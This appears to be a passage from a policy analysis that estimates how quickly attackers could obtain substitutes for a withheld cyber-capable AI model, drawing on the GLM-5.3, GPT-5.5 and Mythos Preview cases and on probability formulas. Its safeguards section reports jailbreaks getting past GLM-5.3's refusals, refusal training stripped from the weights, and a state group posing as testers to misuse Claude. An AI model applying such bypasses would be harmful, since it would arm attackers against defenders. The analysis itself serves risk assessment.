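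An attacker could not necessarily use a rival model as a substitute, even if it had the same ability. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI's safeguards applied to every request. A defender might get approval for security work that OpenAI otherwise blocks, but an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly, since building an exploit can take hundreds of steps and a ban can end the work at any point.

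Safeguards sometimes fail, as Claude's did when the espionage group GTG-1002 posed as security testers. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been a substitute for some attackers and tasks from the day it was released, but the release date alone doesn't establish that. A generally available rival can also shorten the wait for a substitute indirectly, through distillation, in which developers train another model on its outputs. The American agencies allege that Z.ai did this with GPT-5.5.

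### GLM-5.3 after 129 days

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. R1 followed o1 after 130 days, but the similarity is a coincidence. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for another two weeks, so anyone who needed to download them had to wait about 143 days in total. Axios reports that only selected security partners could use the model during those two weeks, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them for free.

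This was sooner than Anthropic had expected. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as such a model, it took just over three months.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, the stage after the initial training on text. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only 59 days earlier. The card describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than Z.ai expected. But according to Axios, Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding flaws, so the company had been training for at least part of this ability.

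Z.ai's case shows how quickly a company that wants this ability can add it to an existing model. A reviewer who estimates substitution times from general benchmark scores could miss such a change until the new model appears.

Z.ai's own tests compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming known flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much worse at turning flaws into attacks (54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench). Nobody had independently verified these scores when Reuters reported them. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is close to the 57% that Mythos Preview got in CAISI's July report, so Z.ai seems to have caught up with that April model but not with Mythos 5.

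Another of Z.ai's tests suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up even with Mythos Preview, the April model. GLM-5.3 built 105 attacks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 built 181 and 247. Reuters doesn't name the test, but the two-hour limit matches ExploitGym's. Mythos Preview built 157 attacks in two hours on ExploitGym. If Z.ai used the same test, GLM-5.3 built two thirds as many in that time, and fewer than 157 even in six hours. The comparison would be rough, because Z.ai and Anthropic may have used different software and settings.

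### Fifty exploits against 56

Anthropic published its own comparison on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, one can calculate the standard error, the typical size of the random variation in such a difference:

standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n)

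Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of attempts per model. With rates of 0.122 and 0.137 and 410 attempts per model, the standard error is about 2.3 points, larger than the 1.5-point difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from Mythos Preview being 3 points worse than GLM-5.3 to 6 points better, so the test doesn't show that either model is ahead. It also doesn't show that they are equally good, since a 6-point lead would mean that Mythos Preview succeeds about 50% more often.

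The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but they probably aren't. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and a model that has exploited a flaw once is likely to manage it again. In the extreme case, GLM-5.3's 50 successes would come from only five flaws. Mythos Preview's successes are probably spread over more flaws, because it had exploited 21 different ones in Anthropic's May test. The totals don't show this difference, although a model that can exploit many flaws occasionally is more useful to an attacker than one that exploits five every time.

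An attacker can also make up for a 12% success rate by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one exploit 54% of the time. An attacker who tests exploits on their own computer can discard the failures without alerting anyone.

ExploitBench tests the model on known, already repaired flaws, so Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for new ones, Kumari reports. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a prepared web page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. These findings are better evidence of a dangerous ability than the benchmark results, because the model can't have memorised exploits for unknown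 flaws. But the researchers were experienced, and less skilled users might not get as far.

### Why the estimated distances differ

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

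The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks in 13 simulated scenarios modelled on real incidents. In these, a model has to choose a way in, move between machines and recover from failed attempts. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 trails the closed models by eight months if it only matches GPT-5.2, and by less if it is further along that progression.

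| Tester | What the test covers | Result for GLM-5.3 | Distance in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for one browser engine | 12%, compared with Mythos Preview's 14% | About 4, from announcement to announcement |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | Best open-weight model so far | About 4 |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | Index of cyber benchmarks | Level with older closed models | 6–7 |
| Irregular | Long attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | Up to 8 |

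These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a single older model on exploit building, which is one step of an attack and the skill Z.ai had improved most. Epoch AI's index averages over more tasks. Irregular's scenarios require the model to keep track of a long operation, and UK AISI had likewise found that GLM-5.2 trailed further on long attacks than on short tasks.

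GLM-5.3 never completed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve. The sets of scenarios differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this difference alone to explain. But open models are improving quickly. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete any of these scenarios.

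This difference affects criminals more than state agencies. An intelligence service with skilled operators can have GLM-5.3 build the exploit and leave the rest of the attack to them, so the four-month figure applies. A small gang that wants a model to run the whole operation could not yet download a reliable one.

The testers have different interests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, wants more regulation and is preparing to go public, as Tom's Hardware notes. It gains from showing that open models are dangerous, but not from showing that a free one matches its own. By September it had a better model, so the comparison with Mythos Preview did it little harm. Z.ai benefits from high scores, and a warning that its model is unusually good at hacking also promotes the model. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, and Irregular sells security work, which is in more demand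 when people worry about AI attacks. Z.ai and Anthropic have opposite reasons to talk about the risk but agree that GLM-5.3 builds exploits well, which makes that finding more credible than any single score.

### The safeguards of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware. But in tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also altered the weights to remove the refusal training, after which GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and kept most of its other abilities. Irregular reports that the official version refused none of the offensive tasks.

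Tom's Hardware points out that altered versions of open models are common on Hugging Face, so GLM-5.3's safeguards probably add very little to the substitution time.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, but Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives 750 billion for GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. At one byte per parameter, a model of the larger size would need 750 gigabytes of memory, or ten chips with 80 gigabytes each. Sixteen such chips would leave room for processing and cost about $23,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour, which a successful ransomware group could afford.

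Some jobs need only a smaller model and little human effort. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known one, and the model combined the two flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Such an exploit works only on computers that don't yet have the fix.

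### What defenders did in the meantime

The first Glasswing members had the model for about 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. Glasswing had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus around 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May, about 220 a day since the announcement. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox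 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a similar search of Firefox 148.

Repairs were much slower. By the same date, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Only 97 of those findings (6%) had a confirmed repair. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found this so odd that he suspected a problem with the data, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check.

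The Cloud Security Alliance also gives a misleading repair rate of less than 1%, which it gets by dividing the 97 repairs by all 10,000 findings. The 97 cover only flaws that Anthropic disclosed to open-source projects, while the 10,000 include flaws that partners found in their own software. Mozilla alone had repaired almost three times as many flaws as the 97. The real share of repaired flaws was probably well above 1%, but no one can calculate it from the published figures.

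The 6% is also an early figure. Many of the disclosures were probably only weeks old, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm a flaw before they repair it. Still, the pace was far too slow to finish before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Even if all 97 repairs came after the announcement, maintainers averaged only about two a day. They would have needed about 15 a day, at least seven times as many, to repair the other 1,499 in time. Anthropic acknowledged in May that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

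A patch protects people only once they install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. A model can exploit that information cheaply, as in the case of the $20.40 exploit. Finding 10,000 flaws during the preparation window therefore helped only to the extent that users installed the patches in time.

Many defenders had less time with the model than the first members, or none. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations were joining the programme. They had at most 87 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect America's critical infrastructure, had no access two weeks after the announcement, when the Discord group did. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from repairs to software they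 use, but they couldn't search their own systems with the model.

### GLM-5.3 in real attacks

As of December 2026, no attack seems to have been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. The reports about its hacking ability describe tests, the latest from October. Nobody seems to have publicly linked the model to the severe vulnerabilities disclosed in October, which made Lambert nervous.

This is only weak evidence that attackers weren't using it. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies, and investigators might find an exploit but be unable to tell which model wrote it, as happened to Google in May. Attackers who prefer older models may also not have switched to GLM-5.3 yet.

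Criminals may also have little use for what set Mythos Preview apart. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. He thinks a privately run agent that helps with many stages of an intrusion would change more than a brilliant exploit builder, and that GLM-5.2 was already good enough to be such an agent. If he is right, the substitute that mattered most to ransomware groups was GLM-5.2, which arrived on 16 June, 70 days after Anthropic's announcement and more than two months before the weights of GLM-5.3.

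## Estimating a substitution time from the cases

A reviewer deciding about a new model needs an estimate of its substitution time before anyone has found a substitute. The main evidence is a handful of past cases, in which developers restricted access to very different degrees. Approved researchers could use LLaMA, ordinary customers could use o1 and Claude Code from the start, and only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview.

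| Model and route | Actor | Start | Substitute | Time | Obtained | Not obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, leaked by a recipient | Anyone | Early 2023 | Early 2023 | About a week | Full weights | Later versions |
| o1, independent development | DeepSeek | 12 Sep 2024 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 days | Competition mathematics, programming | Factual recall |
| Claude Code, commercial access | An extortionist | Feb 2025 | By June 2025 | 4 months at most | Use of the model | Weights, freedom from monitoring |
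| Claude Code, commercial access | GTG-1002, state-sponsored | Feb 2025 | By mid-Sep 2025 | 7 months at most | Use of the model | Weights, freedom from monitoring |
| Mythos Preview, access through a vendor | Discord group | 7 Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 0 days | Use for at least two weeks | Weights |
| Mythos Preview, rival closed model (GPT-5.5) | Customers of OpenAI | 7 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 16 days | Similar scores on older cyber tests | Equal exploit building, freedom from safeguards |
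| Mythos Preview, open release (GLM-5.2) | Anyone with the machines | 7 Apr 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 70 days | Help with many stages of an intrusion | Exploit building |
| Mythos Preview, open release (GLM-5.3) | Z.ai, then anyone with the machines | 7 Apr 2026 | 14 Aug 2026, weights two weeks later | 129 days, then about 143 | Browser exploits | Reliable long attacks |
| Claude Fable 5, distillation | Z.ai | June 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 10 weeks at most | Possibly some of GLM-5.3's abilities | Most cyber answers |
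| Unreleased Claude model, stolen keys | GTG-50020, criminal | 2026 | None | – | Use of models on sale | The unreleased model |
| Closed frontier models, theft of weights | States | – | None known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the cases have in common

Access was the fastest route, but it didn't give users a copy of the model, whereas people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights can still run them.

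Independent development took about four months in both cases that have exact dates. These are only two observations, and both companies already had a strong base model when they started.

An open release gives everyone the model file on the same day, but not everyone can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3 (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, they would cost roughly $90,000 a month.

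Averaging the times in the table would be a mistake. Four of the rows start on the same day with the same model, and two of those end with a model from the same company. The table also has just one failed attempt, because news reports rarely cover groups that try to get a restricted model and give up.

### Combining the routes

An actor has a substitute as soon as one route succeeds. The substitution time is therefore the earliest of the times for the separate routes:

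substitution time = min(time for theft, time for access, time for own development, time until an open release)

An actor who still has no substitute after t months must have failed on every route so far. If the routes are independent, their chances multiply:

chance of no substitute by month t = P(no theft by t) × P(no access by t) × P(no own model by t) × P(no open release by t)

Distillation doesn't need its own term if the estimate for development already allows for it, since a distiller still has to train a model.

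Commey uses the same rule and gives every route a constant rate, so the rates add up. As an illustration that isn't based on data, Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of 1.05 years and a chance of about 7.6% in any month. For ordinary defenders, the assumed rate is 0.70 a year, or an average wait of 1.43 years.

A constant rate describes theft and access reasonably well. Both depend on chance events, such as finding a careless vendor or an employee willing to take a bribe. These are as likely in the first month as in the tenth, so an actor who has failed for six months is not much closer to success than at the start.

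Development is different because the work accumulates. A company almost never has an equivalent model after one month, is quite likely to finish around the usual lag, and may take far longer if something goes wrong. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve applied to the logarithm of the time, has this shape. It needs two inputs, a median and a spread. With a median of 6 months and a spread of 0.5, about two thirds of the outcomes fall between 3.6 and 9.9 months. The chance of finishing within the first two months is 1.4%, but a company that has not finished after five months has a 22% chance of finishing in the sixth.

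Commey suggests extending the constant-rate model by separating the routes in this way. The separation matters most for short periods, because a constant rate for development would predict far too many substitutes in the first weeks.

### A state agency and a criminal group

The estimate needs separate inputs for states and criminals. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models, and that everyone else would use ready-made ones. The substitution time for a criminal group therefore depends on when an open model is released, while for a capable state agency it depends on how long the agency takes to develop its own.

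The inputs in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose a state agency has a 6% chance each month of getting the model through theft or access, and its country's own development takes a median of 6 months, with a spread of 0.5. After five months, the chance that theft and access have both failed is 0.94^5, or 73%, and the chance that development is unfinished is 64%. Multiplying the two gives a 47% chance that the agency has no substitute, and so a 53% chance that it has one. The median substitution time is about 4.8 months, more than a month shorter than the median for development alone.

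Now suppose a criminal group has a 2% chance of gaining access each month and otherwise waits for an open release, which takes a median of 7 months with the same spread. The group's median substitution time is then about 6.4 months.

| Months after the announcement | State agency has a substitute | Criminal group has a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 24% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 20% |
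| 6 | 66% | 45% |
| 9 | 88% | 74% |
| 12 | 96% | 89% |

The range around each median is wide. The agency has a one-in-ten chance of having a substitute within about seven weeks and a one-in-ten chance of still having none after nine and a half months. For the criminal group, the corresponding times are three months and just over twelve months.

AISI found that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, and the medians of 6 and 7 months lie at the upper end of that range. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a general lag of 6 to 12 months, but its sources date from 2024 and 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives six months to a year, but it also notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model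 on a test of practical biological knowledge. Because the gap can vary this much by subject, a lag measured in hacking isn't a reliable estimate for biology, or the reverse.

The criminal group's inputs give about a 21% chance of an open release within 143 days, as happened with GLM-5.3, so by this estimate that release was early but not shocking.

Halving and doubling one input at a time shows which ones deserve the most work.

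| Change | State agency, median in months | Criminal group, median in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Monthly rate of theft and access halved | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Monthly rate of theft and access doubled | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Median of development or release halved | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Median of development or release doubled | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Spread halved | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Spread doubled | 4.1 | 6.0 |

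The development or release time matters most by far, especially for the criminal group, whose result follows it almost exactly. Fortunately, public release dates provide some evidence about this time, whereas theft rates are mostly guesswork. In the first month, however, theft and access matter more. Doubling the agency's rate of theft and access raises its chance of an immediate substitute from 6% to 12%, while halving the development median raises it only to about 7%. A reviewer who worries about the first weeks therefore has to look at the security of the weights and the approved accounts.

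An agency may already be inside the developer's network when the model appears, as the Discord group was inside a vendor's. Assuming a 10% chance of this lowers the agency's median from 4.8 to 4.4 months. A criminal group may need time to set up an open model after its release. Adding a month for this raises the group's median from 6.4 to 7.3 months.

### One group or any group

The figure of 6.4 months applies to one particular criminal group. A reviewer may care more about when the first group gets a substitute, which happens much sooner. If 20 groups each have an independent 2% chance of gaining access per month, there is a 33% chance that at least one gains it in the first month, and the median time until the first one does is 1.7 months.

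Someone got into Mythos Preview on the first day, but a reviewer can't infer much from that about a given gang's chances of getting in.

Multiplying works for access but not for open releases, because all twenty groups are waiting for the same download. Commey acknowledges that the constant-rate model rules out such common shocks.

### Estimating the rate of events nobody has seen

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model, but a theft rate of zero would be absurd. Statisticians have a simple rule for such cases. If the monthly chance of theft is p, the chance of seeing no theft in n months is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

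upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

Here n is the number of model-months (one model observed for one month). Ten leading models observed for a year each make 120 model-months, which gives an upper bound of about 2.5% a month. For Mythos Preview alone, a clean record over the eight months from April to December 2026 rules out only rates above 31% a month. (With so few months, the shortcut 3/n gives 37%, which is too high.)

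Even the 2.5% figure is valid only if somebody would have noticed a theft and made it public. If outsiders learn of one theft in ten, the 120 model-months count as only 12, and the upper bound rises to about 22%. If thefts take years to come to light, the latest months hardly count. Several models of the same company may also share defences, so that one intrusion exposes all of them. Counting companies would then be more accurate than counting models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far from misuse of open-weight models isn't evidence that they are safe.

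The rule gives an upper bound, and a reviewer who uses the bound as the estimate will usually overstate the risk. One way to get a single figure is to start from an expert's guess and let the record correct it:

updated rate = (assumed events + observed events) / (assumed months + observed months)

Suppose experts guess that the chance of a theft is 5% a month, and give that guess about as much weight as having seen one theft in 20 months. After 40 more months with no known theft, their estimate falls to 1/60, or 1.7%, if every theft becomes known. If outsiders learn of only one theft in ten, the 40 months count as 4, and the estimate falls to 1/24, or 4.2%, which is close to the original guess.

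### Errors in the record and the model

The missing cases bias the result in different directions. Successful thefts by intelligence services are the least likely to become public, so the known cases probably make states look slower than they are. Failed attempts also stay hidden, which makes the routes look more reliable than they are. The second bias may be larger for criminals, who attack many companies and report to nobody.

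The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the routes are independent, because one route can speed up another. An agency that steals training methods can develop its own model faster, and a company with a borrowed account can collect answers for distillation. In such cases, multiplying the separate chances understates the risk.

Routes can also succeed or fail together, which has the opposite effect. The state agency in the example can also download open models. If the release of an open model were independent of its own country's development, adding this route would lower the agency's median from 4.8 to 4.2 months. But the same Chinese companies do the domestic development and release the open models, so when their work runs late, both routes are delayed. If the open release always came after the agency had its own access to the model, it would add nothing and the median would stay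 at 4.8 months. The true median is probably between these two figures.

Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can get almost any substitution time, and so can make restrictions look useless or effective. For Mythos Preview, the substitution time was zero for recognising a flaw in a preselected piece of code, 70 days for general help with intrusions if GLM-5.2 was good enough, and 129 days for browser exploits. For long attacks without human help, no equally reliable open model had arrived by the end of the year.

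When two models have close scores, the choice of threshold can also determine whether one counts as a substitute for the other. In the November test by Vals, DeepSeek's open-weight model scored 73% and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model scored 81%, so DeepSeek's model would count as a substitute with a threshold of 70% but not with one of 80%.

### Scores and use

Throughout the record, dated benchmark scores stand in for real use, because most uses have no known date. Semgrep's Drew Dennison warned that a model that detects flaws well may still fail at the later stages of a real attack, SC Magazine UK reports. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to the common benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. If so, Kimi K3 would match a withheld model's scores before it was as useful.

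Results from test networks can mislead in the same direction. Help Net Security reports that AISI's Zero Energy network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the outdated systems found in most companies. A real network might be easier to enter than Zero Energy because of its old systems, or harder because of its human defenders. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had also disabled the OpenAI models' safeguards, so their success doesn't show when a criminal customer could do the same.

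Test scores can also reveal a substitute too late. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. According to Lawfare, open-weight models can't run fully automated campaigns on request, but they speed up experts' work. Lawfare also describes a single hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. So a skilled user may already be able to replace a withheld model with one that fails a test of unaided attacks.

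*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training. It concludes that an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold at a lower released score than a closed one. A state agency may therefore be able to substitute an open-weight model before its released score matches the withheld model's, while a gang that uses the model as released may do so only later. The estimate needs a different threshold for each group, as well as a different rate.

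### How withholding changes the rates

The past lags come mostly from models that anyone could query. Rivals can't distil or study a withheld model, so these lags probably understate how long it would take to replace one.

The size of this effect is unknown. If losing distillation lengthened the state agency's median development time from 6 months to a hypothetical 8, its overall median would rise from 4.8 months to almost 6. The Mythos Preview case gives little sign of a longer wait, since GLM-5.3 took about as long to arrive as R1 had. But Anthropic was selling related models during those months, so Z.ai still had capable models to distill from. A developer that withholds one model but sells closely related ones shouldn't expect the full benefit.

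Withholding a model can also raise the rates of theft and access. Commey lets each actor choose how much effort to spend on getting a substitute, and the optimal amount rises with the value of access. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous to sell, every intelligence service learns which model is worth stealing. GTG-50020 attacked AI companies to reach a model that it couldn't buy.

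The number of approved users also changes over time. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 within two months, so it would have been wrong to assume a constant access rate. If the monthly risk per organisation stayed the same, the overall rate would have roughly quadrupled.

### Published forecasts

The most explicit public forecast is *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, by the anonymous project Citizen Hacker. In April 2026, it gave an 85% probability that unrestricted models would match Mythos Preview before the end of the year.

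The project first measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach scores that closed models had already reached on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. That time fell from 440 days to 106 in roughly two years. The project calls these figures historical context, because some models had seen the test's problems during training. For the forecast itself, it chose three other tests and Mythos Preview's scores on them:

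- 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions
- 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software work
- 83.1% on CyberGym, which asks for demonstration attacks on 1,507 real flaws

Citizen Hacker fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the best scores so far on each of three tests, or a straight line where the curve didn't fit. Its date is when the last of the three fits reaches Mythos Preview's score. To get error margins, it randomly resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the fit each time.

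Fixing the thresholds in advance was good practice, but each main projection rested on five or six data points, and resampling those points can't show what a different growth pattern would look like. The forecast's scope is also unclear. The project describes the date as when an open-weight model catches up, yet its main method tracks the best "non-restricted" model, which could be a closed model on general sale.

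This makes a large difference. On GPQA Diamond, the best closed model on sale was 0.2 points behind Mythos Preview, while the best open one was 6.1 points behind and gaining about 2 points a quarter. At that pace, open models would catch up in about nine months, around January 2027, just after the period to which the project gave an 85% chance. Requiring all three scores also demands more than most attackers need. GLM-5.3, for example, could build browser exploits by August, regardless of its score on science questions.

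Other forecasts were less formal. In May, Anthropic forecast 6 to 12 months, which was too long for browser exploits. Another April article, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, asked whether open models were really 6 to 9 months behind or whether their scores overstated their ability. At building exploits, they were less than 6 months behind.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for leading models. This implies that leading models would reach its level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. GLM-5.3 falls early in that range, although it is an open model and the trend covers leading ones.

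BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicted a temporary defensive advantage for well-resourced organisations and no lasting control. That seems right so far, but it is so general that a substitute appearing after either three months or two years would have confirmed it.

### What expert judgement could add

Experts are most useful for estimating the rates that the public record can't supply, especially for theft. There is some reason for caution, though, because two expert forecasts underestimated the pace of AI. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Anthropic's forecast was also too slow. Two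 errors don't prove a general bias, but both forecasters had unusually good information, so a reviewer should probably give extra weight to early dates.

NCSC expresses uncertain judgements with a "probability yardstick", a British government scale that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. "Highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that in November 2026 NCSC judged it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, and that Russia and China would use AI more routinely in cyber operations.

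These judgements don't give a substitution time, because they cover about two years and don't specify which model an attacker would use or what capabilities it would need. But according to *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge and public sources. It may therefore know of thefts and state uses that outsiders don't, and it could answer narrower questions if asked.

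A forecasting panel would need questions that a neutral person can settle later, such as "Will an open-weight model gain full control in at least 10 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks by 1 March, given a stated number of attempts?" "Will criminals have Mythos-level AI by spring?" is too vague. The organisers can score each forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and give more weight to those who do well over many questions.

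This works for development and open releases, which produce clear results every few months, but it works badly for theft, where a panel might wait ten years to learn whether it was right. For theft, it makes more sense to ask people with different jobs, such as security staff, former intelligence officers and insurers, for separate estimates and to keep the whole range. If half of them say 0.5% a month and the other half say 10%, an average would not show that they disagree.

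### Records a reviewer would need

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, the first of which is the time sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute by any route. AISI's lags don't measure this, because they only compare release dates. Commey asks for records kept from the start, because reconstructing dates afterwards is unreliable.

| Input | Useful record | Who could keep it |
|---|---|---|
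| Theft rate | Dated intrusions and insider cases, including failures; share of staged thefts that the monitoring caught | Developers, intelligence agencies |
| Access rate | Number of people and organisations with access each month; leaked keys and how long they worked | Developers and approved users |
| Development and release time | Dates on which rivals finished, announced and published their models | Developers, evaluators |
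| Time until use | Date on which each kind of actor first ran a new model for the task | Security companies, police, intelligence agencies |
| Threshold | Scores on a task fixed in advance, with the software, budget and safeguards stated | AISI, CAISI, independent testers |

Commey wants at least four dates for every model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and effective use by each kind of actor. The first three are usually public. OpenAI published the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing the model, while DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Estimating a substitution time requires the date of effective use, which is almost always missing.

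The staged thefts in the table would fill another large gap by showing how often a security team notices an attempt. If a developer's own testers try to copy the weights 20 times and the security team notices 15 of the attempts, the reviewer can count each month without a detected theft as three quarters of a month. This is still optimistic, because a major intelligence service is probably better at hiding than the testers, but much better than assuming that somebody would notice every theft.

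Evaluators and developers have already documented models that could serve as substitutes. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, while preparing to release gpt-oss, compared the model's dangerous abilities with those of systems attackers could already use. The comparison included three Chinese open-weight models, a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1, and a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, which approximated what someone could get by bypassing the closed model's safeguards. A review of a withheld model could use a similar list and add the date each system became available.

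The estimate needs updating whenever new foreign weights appear or the cost of running a model falls sharply. Most of the missing information is sensitive, but a reviewer could calculate a rate without victims' names or attackers' methods. The reviewer would only need to know how many models an agency or developer watched, for how many months, how many thefts it knows of, and how likely it would have been to notice a theft.

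## Whether a short substitution time is a reason to release

Suppose a reviewer estimates that criminal groups will have a substitute for a new model in about four months. Some people would take that as a reason to release the model now. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers will soon have an equivalent model.
2. Withholding this one therefore prevents little harm.
3. Withholding it also costs honest users and defenders something.
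4. So the developer should release it.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, comes close to arguing that a short substitution time is a reason to release Mythos Preview. Other writers accept only part of this argument. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* agrees that restricting release "only buys time", but sees that time as a useful head start for defenders.

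### Whether attackers will soon have an equivalent

R Street Institute relies partly on AISLE's test, in which small models recognised one of the best-known flaws found by Mythos Preview, in code already picked out for them. It also compares scores on CyberGym, where Claude Opus 4.6, which is commercially available, reproduced 66.6% of known flaws and Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1%. These results are good evidence that attackers could already replace part of what Mythos Preview does, but its lead was much larger in building exploits. R Street's remaining example is a claim by the Japanese developer Sakana AI that its own system matches Mythos.

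Events have supported the first step more strongly than this evidence does. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CEPS, described an open equivalent of Mythos within 18 months as the pessimistic scenario. An open equivalent for browser exploits arrived about ten weeks later.

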